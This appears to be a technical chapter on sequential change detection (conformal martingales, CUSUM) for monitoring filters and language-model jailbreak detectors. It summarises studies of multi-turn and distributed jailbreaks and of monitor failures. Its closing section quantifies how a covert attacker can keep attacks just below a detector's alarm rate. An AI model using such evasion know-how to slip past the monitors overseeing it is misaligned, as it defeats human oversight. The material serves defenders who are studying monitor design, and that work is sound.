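Even here the operator had to define what counts as normal. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* removes this step too, by detecting any departure from a single unchanging distribution. For more than two decades, though, the conformal test martingale has been the main tool for detecting such departures.

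### From strange inputs to a running bet

A conformal test martingale uses each observation to bet that something has changed. The filter's operator can use one to check whether incoming emails are starting to look different, without knowing how their features are distributed.

The first step is to give each email a nonconformity score, which is higher for emails that look stranger. The score could be the email's distance to the most similar email in the training data. Any score gives a valid test, but a test with a poorly chosen score may miss the change.

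Next, the detector ranks the new score among all the scores so far and converts the rank into a p-value:

p_n = (number of higher scores + U × number of equal scores) / n

Here n is the number of emails so far, the equal scores include the new one, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the new email is the third strangest of 100, its p-value is between 0.02 and 0.03. As long as the emails are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the emails look like. (A weekly cycle would break this assumption. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, suggest adding new observations in shuffled batches.)

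The third step is the bet, in which a betting function g multiplies the detector's imaginary wealth by g(p). The function must average 1 over all p-values, so that the bet is fair while nothing has changed. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple betting function that multiplies wealth by 1.5 if the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. With this function, wealth grows if strange emails become more common.

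Wealth starts at 1, and the accumulated wealth S_n is the product of all the factors so far. Ville's inequality limits how often it can grow large by chance:

P(S_n ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

If the monitor raises an alarm only when wealth reaches 100, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, no matter how long monitoring lasts. This is a much stronger guarantee than an average run length (ARL), which allows any number of false alarms as long as they are far enough apart on average.

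### Why the bet has to restart

The drawback of this guarantee is that a detector that keeps making fair bets usually loses money. With Volkhonskiy and colleagues' simple bet, a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.75, so after 100 emails with no change, typical wealth has fallen from 1 to about 0.0000006. If the detector wins every bet after the change, it needs 12 wins to reach a wealth of 100 when the change comes at the start, but typically 47 when it comes after 100 emails and 367 when it comes after 1,000.

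Vovk and colleagues use a more cautious method, the Simple Jumper. It divides its wealth between a bet on low p-values, a bet on high ones and no bet, and moves a little of it between them at every step. Even so, its median wealth after a million observations without a change was 10^−1720. Its expected wealth is still 1, but only because of enormous wins too rare to appear in any simulation.

Volkhonskiy and colleagues apply the same remedy as CUSUM, adding up the logarithms of the factors and resetting the sum to zero whenever it turns negative. Equivalently, the detector computes the ratio S_n/S_i of its current wealth to its wealth at every earlier time i, and raises an alarm when the largest ratio reaches c. A Shiryaev–Roberts version uses the sum of the ratios instead of the largest one. Both have an ARL of at least c, but neither keeps the guarantee about false alarms over an unlimited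 period.

Volkhonskiy and colleagues had no proof that the reset version controlled false alarms and checked this only by simulation. *Testing randomness* (2019) provided the theory using the Shiryaev–Roberts version. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) proves what it calls perfect validity and shows that a related method using e-values instead of p-values can lack it.

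An operator can also calibrate a conformal CUSUM without any data. When nothing has changed, the p-values behave like random numbers between 0 and 1, so simulating them gives the false-alarm rate for any exchangeable stream. Vovk and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs and found that a threshold of 400,000 keeps the chance of a false alarm in the first million observations below 1%. The general bound, which divides the number of observations by the threshold, would require 100 million.

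### From white wine to red

Vovk and colleagues tested all three procedures on the Wine Quality dataset, which contains measurements and quality ratings for 4,898 white wines and 1,599 red ones. In each of 1,000 runs, they trained a model to predict the ratings of 1,000 white wines. They then fed the detector another 1,000 white wines, followed by 1,000 red ones, and counted how many red wines it took to raise an alarm. The alarm thresholds were 100 for the plain martingale, 10,000 for CUSUM and 1,000,000 for Shiryaev–Roberts. The median delays were:

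| Model and score | Plain martingale | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, signed prediction error | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Random forest, signed prediction error | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Random forest, size of error only | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Support vector regression, signed prediction error | 156 | 156 | 142 |
| Support vector regression, size of error only | 720 | 721 | 562 |
| Distance to nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |

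The choice of score mattered far more than the choice of procedure. Ignoring the sign of the error roughly tripled the delay for the random forest, presumably because the model's errors on red wines tend to have the same sign. With support vector regression and unsigned errors, at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm.

The fastest score was the distance to the nearest training wine, and it doesn't use the ratings. An operator could compute a score like it immediately, without waiting for labels. But it also reacts to changes in the inputs that don't make the model any less accurate, and Vovk and colleagues point out that those require no retraining. (A weighted variant of these martingales, WATCH, can allow for some such changes.)

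The experiment hardly tests the problem that CUSUM is meant to solve, because only 1,000 observations came before the change. Vovk and colleagues estimate that a CUSUM rule starts to outperform the plain martingale at roughly that point. The change was also abrupt, with every observation switching from white to red at once. Where hostile emails are rare, detection would take much longer unless the score distinguished them from other emails.

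### How fast a distribution-free detector can be

Until recently there was little theory about the detection delays of conformal detectors. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the standard ones can be very slow. The plain martingale's delay can grow in proportion to the number of observations before the change. For CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts with an average run length of γ, the delay can grow as fast as √γ, although growth of order log γ is achievable.

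A single betting function may have the wrong shape for the change. In one example, the detector bets on high p-values, but after the change the p-values cluster in the middle, so its wealth keeps shrinking. Mixing several bets from the start doesn't solve this, because before the change the remaining wealth shifts to whichever bet loses wealth most slowly, and that bet may be the wrong one for the change that eventually comes.

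Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore start a fresh mixture of bets at every possible change point. Their detector also learns which ranks were common in the last short block of observations and reorders the ranks to bet on those. They prove that its delay is about (log γ)/D(P1‖P0), where P0 and P1 are the unknown distributions before and after the change. A CUSUM given both distributions has the same leading term, and they show that no detector can improve on it when changes come late.

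The theorem assumes independent observations, a single abrupt change and a finite, positive divergence between P1 and P0. The number of observations before the change must also grow without limit, staying much larger than log γ and much smaller than γ.

The result also concerns extremely rare false alarms. The detector learns the common ranks from a histogram, and under the paper's formula for the number of bins, the histogram has only one bin until log γ reaches 256. That corresponds to an ARL of about 10^111, so at any realistic setting the learning step does nothing. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the work per observation grows with the square of the time elapsed.

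The simulations used a simpler version without the learning step. The data came from a normal distribution whose mean jumped from 0 to 1.2, with 50 streams for each change point. When the change came latest in the stream, the plain martingale's median detection delay was about 350 times as long as the delay with restarted bets. Restarted bets also beat the existing conformal CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts detectors in a test with an average run length (ARL) of 10,000. Restarting is probably the part worth copying for now.

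They also show that early changes can be hard to detect. If the number of observations before the change is fixed, no distribution-free detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α can guarantee more than an α chance of detecting whatever change occurs. If a stream changes after ten emails, only those ten distinguish it from a stream that never changed. Vovk and colleagues saw a related effect in some of their wine runs, where wealth eventually stopped growing because red wine was no longer unusual. An operator can reduce the problem by starting the detector on a large stored sample of past traffic.

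### Ignoring attacks the defender already knows

All of these detectors are designed to raise an alarm at any change. But attackers often go back to an old method, and an operator who already has a defence against it may not want an alarm each time. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a detector that is meant to react only to unfamiliar methods of jailbreaking, which means writing prompts to defeat a language model's safeguards.

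They define an attack source as one attack method applied to one target model. Let P1 to PK be the distributions of prompts from the K known sources, and let Q_t be the distribution that generates the prompt at time t. The detector tests

H0: Q_t is one of P1, …, PK

against the alternative that Q_t is none of them. A switch from P1 to P2 is a change, but H0 is still true, so the detector should stay quiet.

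The detector monitors the target model's hidden representations, which are the numbers the model computes from a prompt before it answers. It compresses these to at most 32 dimensions, measures how far each prompt is from each known source, and converts each distance into a p-value using stored examples from that source. A small p-value is evidence that the prompt did not come from that source.

The main version, Persist-3, averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each known source. It then takes the smallest average, which measures the evidence against the source that fits best. It raises an alarm when this number stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, so each decision depends only on the last 12 prompts. A second version, SR-DKW, feeds conservatively adjusted p-values into a Shiryaev–Roberts sum that covers the whole stream.

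Qian and colleagues used 11 attack methods, four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and harmful requests from two public benchmarks. They held out one method at a time as the unseen source, which gave 330 combinations of benchmark, model, held-out method and random seed. They set the thresholds using known sources only. In the main test, each stream had 1,000 prompts and any switch came at prompt 501:

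| | Persist-3 | SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in streams from one known source | 0 of 1,835 | 0 of 1,835 |
| Alarms in streams that switch between known sources | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Switches to an unseen source detected | 45.8% | 64.8% |

Both versions almost never flagged familiar attacks, but Persist-3 missed more than half of the new ones. The detection rates are also uncertain because there were only 11 methods. The 95% interval for Persist-3's rate is 33.5% to 62.7%.

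The delays come from a separate test with 40 prompts before and after each switch. Persist-3 detected 47% of the unseen sources, after 8.9 prompts on average, and SR-DKW detected 69%, after 12.2. These averages leave out the sources that the detectors missed, so they make detection look faster than it is. A typical Persist-3 alarm came while its 12-prompt memory still included prompts from the old source. A switch between two known sources can also cause an alarm while the memory holds prompts from both, because neither source fits all of them. In this test, all 507 first alarms after such a switch came within 11 prompts. An early alarm is therefore weaker evidence of a new method than a later one.

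Qian and colleagues also replayed 50 of the combinations alongside two existing filters that judge each prompt separately. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. Adding Persist-3 raised the share of successful attacks that the system caught from 39.7% to 47.1% with one filter and from 30.4% to 37.4% with the other. SR-DKW added about ten percentage points with each filter. The calculation assumes that review always stops the attack. Extra reviews can only catch more attacks, so these gains don't show that the detector's alarms are better timed than those of another trigger that led to the same number of reviews.

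The detector often misses new methods that resemble a known one. Across the 11 methods, the detection rate correlated at 0.98 with the distance to the nearest known source. Similar representations don't guarantee that the old defence still works, so some of the missed methods could be dangerous.

False alarms become a problem on long streams. In a follow-up test with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%, SR-DKW raised no false alarms in streams of 40 prompts, but it raised them in 3.5% of streams of 200 and 14.8% of streams of 1,000. Persist-3 raised them in 1.0% of streams of 1,000. Neither version has an ARL guarantee or the protection of Ville's inequality, because both compare every prompt with the same stored examples, and any quirk in those examples affects all the p-values. Qian and colleagues also built a plain betting martingale from the unadjusted p-values and set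 it to a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it raised one in about 18% of the streams.

The test streams also contained only attack prompts. In a real service, most prompts come from ordinary users, and these would presumably look like an unknown source too. The operator would first have to separate attacks from ordinary prompts, and new attack methods are designed to make that difficult.

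When attacks switch quickly between sources, Persist-3 both raises false alarms and misses unseen sources. It raised false alarms in 61% of streams that changed from one known source to another every five prompts. When streams alternated between an unseen source and a known one every three prompts, it raised an alarm in only 8% of the unseen stretches, compared with 45% when each stretch lasted 12 prompts. It still caught the unseen source at least once in 61% of the streams that alternated every three prompts. Qian and colleagues switched sources on a fixed schedule and didn't test an attacker who watches the detector and times each switch to keep the evidence low.

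## Choosing what to monitor, and how well it has worked on real attacks

A change detector reacts only to the number it receives, so the choice of that number often matters more than the choice of detector, as it did in the wine experiment. The operator of a filter has five main candidates:

| Monitored statistic | What it costs | How late it arrives | Changes it misses | Ordinary changes that set it off |
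|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed errors | People have to label a sample | Hours to days | Attacks that fool the labellers too | Few, mainly new kinds of input that the model really does get wrong |
| Model confidence | Almost nothing | At once | Attacks that the model gets wrong with confidence | Unfamiliar topics or languages |
| Input features | Little | At once | Attacks that leave the measured features alone | Almost anything, such as a sales campaign or a new customer |
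| Internal representations | Access to the model's internals, and refitting after each retraining | At once | New attacks that resemble familiar inputs | New topics, languages or groups of users |
| Mix of attack types | Someone has to classify each attack | As late as the labels | New methods filed under an old type, or growth in every type at once | Few, unless ordinary inputs pass for attacks |

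Counting confirmed errors is the most direct way to measure the harm. Sethi and Kantardzic compared it with two statistics that need fewer labels, on four streams of 20,000 inputs based on phishing pages, mouse movements, handwritten digits and synthetic data. Halfway through each stream, simulated attackers began to evade the model, avoiding inputs they expected it to be unsure about. A detector that tracked the share of low-confidence inputs missed all four changes. A detector that tracked errors caught all four, but it received a label for every input immediately after the model's prediction.

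Their own method also caught all four. It divides the input features between two models, one that makes the predictions and one that stays hidden, and tracks how often the two disagree. Attackers who have learned to fool the visible model usually fool the hidden one only in part. After an alarm, the method requests 500 labels to check whether accuracy has fallen, so it needed labels for only 2.5% to 5% of each stream. On the phishing data, its average accuracy was 90% to 91%, compared with 69% without updates and 94% with full labelling. However, the deployed model can use only half of the features. Half of the inputs in these streams were also malicious, which makes a change in attacks far easier to detect than when one input in fifty is malicious.

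A classifier's confidence is a more useful signal when attackers are not trying to keep it high. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, tested it on windows of 10 to 1,000 images. The shifts included simulated adversarial changes, noise, rotation and unfamiliar photographs, and each shift affected every image in the window. Their detector counts how many images exceed each of ten confidence thresholds and raises an alarm when too few do. With one standard image classifier and windows of 50 images, it ranked a shifted window above a normal one 95% of the time, compared with 87% for a statistical test on the classifier's output probabilities and 81% for the same test on its internal representations. With 1,000 images, the test reached nearly 100% on output probabilities and 86% on internal representations, so internal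 representations are not always the better choice. The detector reacts only to a fall in confidence, so attacks that cause confident mistakes would not set it off.

Monitoring input features can reveal a change very quickly, because the operator can measure them on all 20,000 passed inputs a day instead of a labelled sample of 200. Suppose 10% of passed emails normally contain a link to an image, and the 800 extra missed attacks all contain one. The share of emails with such a link rises to 13.6%. A CUSUM detector tuned to that rise, with one false alarm allowed every 100 days, needs about 2,200 emails to detect it, which arrive in less than three hours. The labelled sample takes 1.9 days plus labelling time. However, a harmless newsletter that makes up 4% of the traffic and contains the same kind of link would trigger the same alarm.

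Internal representations contain more information about an input than a few chosen features do, but an operator who rents a model and receives only text from it can't monitor them. A new attack method can also produce representations close to those of a known method, and the multi-source jailbreak detector mostly missed such methods.

The mix of attack types is the closest of the five to the attack pattern itself. However, in the running example only about four missed attacks a day reach the labellers, far too few to follow several types from day to day. Blocked attacks are more plentiful, but the filter already recognises them. The mix can also change harmlessly, such as when attackers return to an old trick that the filter still stops.

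For most operators, the best approach is probably to monitor a statistic that is easy to compute, use it as an early warning that triggers extra labelling, and then use confirmed errors to judge whether the model has become worse.

### Which inputs to label

Labeling only the inputs that the filter flags hides the attacks it misses, even though attacks are common among flagged inputs. Suppose attackers send 2,000 attacks a day, of which the filter blocks 1,600 and passes 400. After the attackers change methods, it blocks 800 and passes 1,200. Labels on blocked inputs would still show that the filter is nearly always right when it blocks something. The only visible sign of the change would be a fall in the number of blocked attacks, which could be mistaken for a fall in the number of attacks sent.

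User reports have a similar gap, since people report only the attacks they notice. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so there may be nobody to report it. The operator therefore needs a random sample of the inputs that the filter passed, as in the running example.

The sample doesn't have to be even, as long as every passed input has some known chance of selection. Suppose a cheap score picks out the most suspicious 5% of passed inputs, and this group of 1,000 contains half of the 400 missed attacks. The operator labels 100 inputs a day from this group and 100 from the other 19,000, and runs a separate CUSUM detector on each. Both can keep the threshold of 9.90, because each detector receives half of the labels and gets half of the false-alarm allowance. If each detector is tuned to the rise in its own group, the approximate delays are:

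| Where the 800 extra missed attacks fall | Even sample of 200 | 100 labels from each group | All 200 from the suspicious group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half in each group | 1.9 days | 0.3 days | 0.1 days |
| None in the suspicious group | 1.9 days | 2.3 days | Never detected |

Splitting the labels makes detection much faster when the new attack gets a suspicious score, and only slightly slower when it doesn't. Labelling only suspicious inputs has the same problem as labelling only flagged ones, but to a lesser degree.

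To estimate the total number of missed attacks from an uneven sample, the operator has to weight each label by the number of inputs it represents. Here a label from the suspicious group represents 10 inputs and any other label represents 190. If the labellers find 20 missed attacks in the suspicious group and one in the rest, the estimate is 20 × 10 + 1 × 190, or 390. Without the weights, the operator would estimate that more than 10% of passed inputs are attacks.

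The inputs to label after an alarm need to be chosen with the same care. Sethi and Kantardzic's basic method labels the next 500 inputs, which would include only about ten attacks if one input in fifty were hostile. They suggest looking for rare attacks among the inputs on which their two models disagree.

### Token entropy within one prompt

Some jailbreaks add a machine-generated passage to a harmful request. As a language model processes such a prompt, its uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word) tends to rise where the added passage begins. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) treats this rise as a change point.

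They measure the uncertainty by its entropy,

H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the model's probability that token v comes next. H_t is zero if the model is certain and grows as more tokens become plausible. The detector compares each value with the median over the system prompt, which is the operator's fixed set of instructions at the start of every request. It divides the difference by a measure of spread and adds up the results with CUSUM.

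The main benchmark had 1,012 attack prompts from five methods and 1,012 harmless questions and instructions for each of six open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the harmless prompts so that, on average, the models gave them about the same probability as the more fluent attacks. The baseline, windowed perplexity, looks for the least probable stretch of text in each prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On Llama-2-7B, CUSUM scored 0.82 and the best version of the baseline scored 0.74. CUSUM also scored higher on four of the other models and tied on the fifth.

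In a separate test on 724 attacks and 790 harmless prompts, CUSUM caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 29% of the harmless prompts, while windowed perplexity caught 82% and flagged 37%.

Most of the improvement seems to come from accumulating evidence, not from using entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues ran CUSUM on each token's improbability instead of entropy, F1 on Llama-2-7B rose to 0.87. Without accumulation, F1 was 0.73 for improbability and 0.70 for entropy. They kept entropy because it let them take the baseline from the system prompt.

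A false-alarm rate of 29% is too high for blocking prompts. If 4.2% of prompts were hostile, only about one alarm in nine would be a real attack. The detector is better used to choose which prompts need a check that takes more compute. In a stream of 17,297 prompts with that share of attacks, it chose which ones to send to LLaMA Guard, a separate safety classifier. This avoided 42% of the calls and lowered the share of attacks caught from 85% to 82%.

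The CUSUM guarantees don't apply here because successive tokens depend strongly on one another and the entropy score is not a likelihood ratio. The standard setting also subtracts nothing at each step, so the sum has no tendency to fall back down if a harmless prompt has the same average entropy as the system prompt. Even with independent tokens, the average run length would then grow only with the square of the threshold, not exponentially, and long harmless prompts would be more likely to cause false alarms than short ones. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that a strong shift in harmless prompts could require recalibration.

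The tests on unfamiliar attacks left out one attack method when setting the threshold, then measured detection of that method. At the standard setting, CUSUM's advantage disappeared, with average F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.49 against 0.47 to 0.51 for the baseline. These scores are lower than the earlier ones partly because each test had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. CUSUM's score was still informative, ranking attacks above harmless prompts about as well as the simpler baseline did.

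### Risk scores within a conversation

Other jailbreaks unfold over several turns, none of which looks very harmful alone. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to raise an alarm before the model complies. After each user message, it converts the internal representations of the target model, Qwen2.5-7B, to a risk score between 0 and 1. CUSUM then adds up the log-odds of these scores, each minus the average log-odds in harmless conversations.

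When the sum is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream also uses a small model to predict how the conversation might continue over three turns. It predicts eight continuations with messages drawn from past attacks and eight with harmless messages. If the attack continuations raise the sum much more than the harmless ones do, SafeDream raises an alarm early.

The largest test used about 30,700 attack conversations of around five turns each, with harmless conversations on matching topics. The baselines included WildGuard, which judges each turn separately, and TARS, a method of training the target model to refuse harmful requests:

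| | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Average warning before compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDream without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |
| SafeDream without simulated continuations | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 turns |
| TARS | 85.4% | 5.9% | 0.38 turns |
| WildGuard | 72.6% | 22.4% | −0.53 turns |

The negative figure means that WildGuard raised its alarm after the model had complied. As usual, CUSUM raised fewer false alarms but detected attacks later and missed a few more. Results on two smaller benchmarks were similar, with false-alarm rates of 6.6% and 8.0%.

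Real users would probably cause more false alarms than the harmless test conversations, which GPT-4o wrote. Yan and colleagues regenerated any conversation that at least one of three safety classifiers flagged, which removed the borderline cases most likely to confuse a detector. They also trained SafeDream on the attack collections that supplied its test conversations, and they say that entirely new families of attack may require retraining. They tested only one target model.

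### Related requests across accounts

An attacker can also split a harmful task across many accounts, so that no single conversation reveals it. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that combines evidence from different users.

A language model gives each request a suspiciousness score. The monitor then groups the request with similar ones from other accounts and keeps the most suspicious examples in each group. If the highest scores in a group add up to more than a threshold, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, another language-model call reviews the related requests together. This review is rare enough that it adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

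Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 simulated cyberattack tasks, mixed into recorded harmless traffic from coding and web-browsing assistants. The baseline was the same language model judging each conversation separately. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests:

| Harmless conversations per hostile one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
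|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |

When allowed more false alarms in the larger stream, the monitor caught 85% of attacks while refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations. The baseline had to refuse 9.0% to catch as many. Combining accounts helps, but it still leaves many innocent users affected. With 272 hostile conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, even the 1.47% rate means refusing about 400 harmless conversations.

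Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor, and it also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. People who develop a jailbreak tend to reuse variants of it across sessions and accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer. This is encouraging for detecting new attack methods, because a method that spreads should also produce related activity in many accounts.

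### The conversation monitor that missed most attacks

CUSUM did much worse in *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026). They ran 6,000 four-turn conversations on six open-weight models, using attacks that spread a harmful goal over several harmless-looking turns. The attacks succeeded in 2,526 conversations. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of these (306) and in 15.1% of the other 3,474 (523).

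The auditors tested Sequential Monitors, not SafeDream. Sequential Monitors is a published framework in which a monitor checks the conversation after each turn and either stops it or lets it continue. The framework doesn't specify how to combine evidence from different turns, so the auditors added a CUSUM rule. Earlier work had reported a 93% success rate for the monitor on a different benchmark, where the auditors believe the individual turns looked more suspicious.

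CUSUM works only if the average increment is negative in ordinary conversations and positive once an attack begins. Pratap and colleagues conclude that these attacks did not meet the second condition. Each turn looked polite and harmless, so its score stayed in the normal range and the sum kept falling back to zero. The attack had already succeeded by the time the conversation as a whole looked harmful.

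That explanation is plausible, but the alarm rates alone don't establish it. The 3,474 "clean" conversations appear to be failed attacks, not ordinary conversations. An alarm on a failed attack is arguably correct, so 15.1% is not the false alarm rate for ordinary users. The comparison also can't show whether the score separates attacks from normal use. A monitor might even flag failed attacks more often than successful ones, because a model is most likely to refuse the most obvious attacks.

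The test may have made detection harder in two ways. Half of the conversations used a simple keyword scorer and half used a language model, and the published results combine them, so poor results from the keyword scorer could hide better ones from the language model. Four turns also leave little time to accumulate evidence. If the operator limits the chance of a false alarm in four turns to 5%, the bound of m/e^b from the section on CUSUM gives a threshold of 4.4. To reach it, the turns must add an average of 1.1 each, and a turn that adds 1.1 is about three times as probable in an attack as in an ordinary conversation. A calibrated threshold would be lower, but a few mildly suspicious turns would still not reach it.

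Even so, nearly all of the 6,000 conversations were probably attacks, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 829 of them. SafeDream relies on the same assumption about rising scores. It may satisfy it better because it trains its scores on multi-turn attacks, but nobody has compared the two on the same conversations. Before using CUSUM on conversations, an operator should compute the average increment for ordinary conversations and for recorded attacks of each known type. If the average for some type of attack is not clearly positive, CUSUM will usually miss attacks of that type, whatever the threshold.

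### From single attacks to a changed pattern

For the token-entropy detector, SafeDream and the audited monitor, the change point is where a single attack begins within a prompt or conversation, not when attackers adopt a new method. Brown and colleagues' monitor detects one coordinated attack across several accounts. Sethi and Kantardzic and Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested for changes in a whole stream or window of inputs, but they simulated the changes. None of these studies followed real attackers as they changed methods, although the JailbreaksOverTime dataset, which the section on retraining covers, comes closer.

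A detector for single attacks can supply the statistic to monitor, even if it is too unreliable to block anything. Suppose the operator runs one on all 20,000 passed inputs a day, and it flags 84% of attacks and 29% of harmless inputs, as the token-entropy detector does. If missed attacks rise from 2% to 6% of passed inputs, the share flagged rises from 30.1% to 32.3%. With one false alarm allowed every 100 days, a CUSUM detector tuned to that rise needs about 12,800 inputs, or 15 hours, to detect it.

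This calculation assumes that both error rates stay the same, but a change in attacks can easily alter them. If the detector flags the new attack method no more often than harmless inputs, the share of flagged inputs falls from 30.1% to 29.0% while missed attacks triple. An operator watching only for a rise would miss this. Changes in ordinary use can cause a false alarm. If the detector starts to flag 31.2% of harmless inputs instead of 29%, perhaps because more users write in another language, the result looks the same as the rise in attacks to 6%.

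The published detection rates therefore show that a score helps detect the attacks in the test, but not how it will respond to a new attack method. Tests that hold out a whole attack method come closest to measuring that, and the token-entropy detector lost its advantage in those tests. The false-alarm rates also don't transfer directly to a continuous stream of traffic, because they apply to separate prompts or conversations. None of the three single-attack studies measured an average run length for such a stream.

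How an operator combines the scores also matters. Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared the average single-image confidence score in a window with its normal average. With 1,000 images and the same classifier as before, this ranked shifted windows above normal ones only 88% to 90% of the time, while methods that used the whole distribution of outputs came close to 100%. A change can alter how many inputs have middling scores while barely moving the average. It is safer to monitor the share of inputs above several thresholds, and to watch for both rises and falls.

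An operator with a few months of labelled missed attacks can test any of these statistics before relying on it. The operator sorts the attacks by date, mixes them into ordinary traffic from the same weeks, and records whether the statistic changed when the attackers changed methods. Computing the statistic on the same traffic without the attacks shows how often ordinary changes would have raised an alarm.

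## When the attacker targets the detector

Most of the attacks in an operator's archive came from people who weren't trying to avoid a change detector. Attackers who suspect one is running can keep their attacks too weak to set it off, stop before it has enough evidence, or feed it false data.

### Attacks too weak to raise an alarm

The CUSUM detector tuned to 6% has a break-even rate of 3.65%. An attacker who holds the share of missed attacks just below that rate gets about 330 extra attacks a day through the filter, or 1.65% of the 20,000 inputs it passes daily.

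On average, the same limit applies to uneven patterns of attack, because extra missed attacks add to a sum that otherwise falls over time. Each extra missed attack has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the labellers, and if it does, it adds 1.14 more to the sum than a harmless input would. In quiet periods, a sum above zero falls by about 3.8 a day, which is as much as 330 extra missed attacks add on average. Raising the sum from zero to the threshold of 9.90 would take about 870 extra missed attacks if the sum didn't fall. An attacker can therefore expect to stay below the threshold for roughly 870 extra missed attacks, plus 330 for every day the attack lasts.

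Random variation makes this harder for the attacker. At exactly 3.65%, the sum has no tendency to rise or fall, but it fluctuates enough to reach the threshold after about 11.5 days on average. There is only about a 4% chance of an alarm in the first two days, which is about how long it takes to detect a jump to 6%. A more patient attacker can choose a lower rate, go undetected for longer and do more harm in total.

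A second detector tuned to a rise to 3% has a break-even rate of 2.47%, which lowers the limit from 330 extra missed attacks a day to 93. To give the pair the same guaranteed ARL as the single detector, the operator has to raise both thresholds by log 2, to 10.60. This delays detection of a jump to 6% by 26 labels, or about three hours. The operator can instead leave both at 9.90 and accept up to twice as many false alarms.

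| Missed-attack rate | Extra missed attacks a day | Alarm with one detector | Total before the alarm | Alarm with two detectors | Total before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 800 | 1.9 days | 1,480 | 2.0 days | 1,580 |
| 3.65% | 330 | 11.5 days | 3,800 | 10 days | 3,400 |
| 3% | 200 | 60 days | 12,000 | 24 days | 4,800 |
| 2.47% | 93 | 540 days | 50,000 | 140 days | 13,000 |

The figures for two detectors use the average delay of the faster one, so the real delays are somewhat shorter.

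More detectors would help with even smaller rises, but only up to a point. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows what ARL the operator requires and chooses the strength of the attack accordingly. Their analysis gives the operator a large advantage, because it tunes CUSUM to exactly the distribution that the attacker picks. They prove that two older approximations become exact as f1 approaches f0, under conditions that they verify for normal and exponential data:

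ARL ≈ (e^b − b − 1) / D(f0‖f1)

delay ≈ (e^(−b) + b − 1) / D(f1‖f0)

For an attack of fixed strength, the detection delay still grows with the logarithm of the average run length to a false alarm (ARL). But if the attacker weakens the attack enough to keep the ARL multiplied by the divergence below a constant, the delay grows in direct proportion to the ARL. In the extreme case, the detector raises an alarm no sooner than it would have without an attack.

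Very weak attacks also do little harm, so the attacker has to balance strength against detection delay. In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025), Ramtin, Nain and Towsley studied a continuously observed signal and defined harm as strength multiplied by delay. They found that the most harmful strength shrinks in proportion to 1/√ARL, and that the harm at that strength grows in proportion to √ARL.

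For the running example with a true ARL of 20,000 labels, these formulas put the worst case at a missed-attack rate of about 2.3%. At that rate, about 65 extra attacks a day get through for 23 days, or 1,500 in total, twice as many as with a jump to 6%. Raising the ARL to 2 million labels would delay detection of a jump to 6% by only about 170 labels, but would let a careful attacker get ten times as many attacks through. The threshold of 9.90 has a true ARL of about 1.6 million labels, so part of the harm in the table comes from a threshold much stricter than the operator intended.

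### What a sequential test can guarantee

Ramtin and colleagues' attacker keeps to one strength, unlike the attacker in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, who adapts at every step and can even see the detector's running total. The paper proves that a detector tuned to a single rate can let harm grow in proportion to time, because an attacker can stay between the normal rate and the break-even rate. With a mixture detector that covers the whole range of higher rates, the excess grows only with about the square root of time. Over H labels, with a chance of at most α of any false alarm and a normal rate of p0, the number of missed attacks in the sample can exceed the normal rate by at most

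√(½H × (log(H/α) + (1 − p0)/(4p0))) + 1

before the alarm. This holds whatever the attacker does, provided that the labels are correct and the system shuts down permanently at the alarm.

The bound is loose when missed attacks are rare. For a month of 6,000 labels and α = 5%, it allows 269 extra missed attacks in the sample, or about 900 a day in the full traffic. Over a year, the bound falls to about 270 a day. It would be tighter if the formula accounted for the low variance of rare-event counts.

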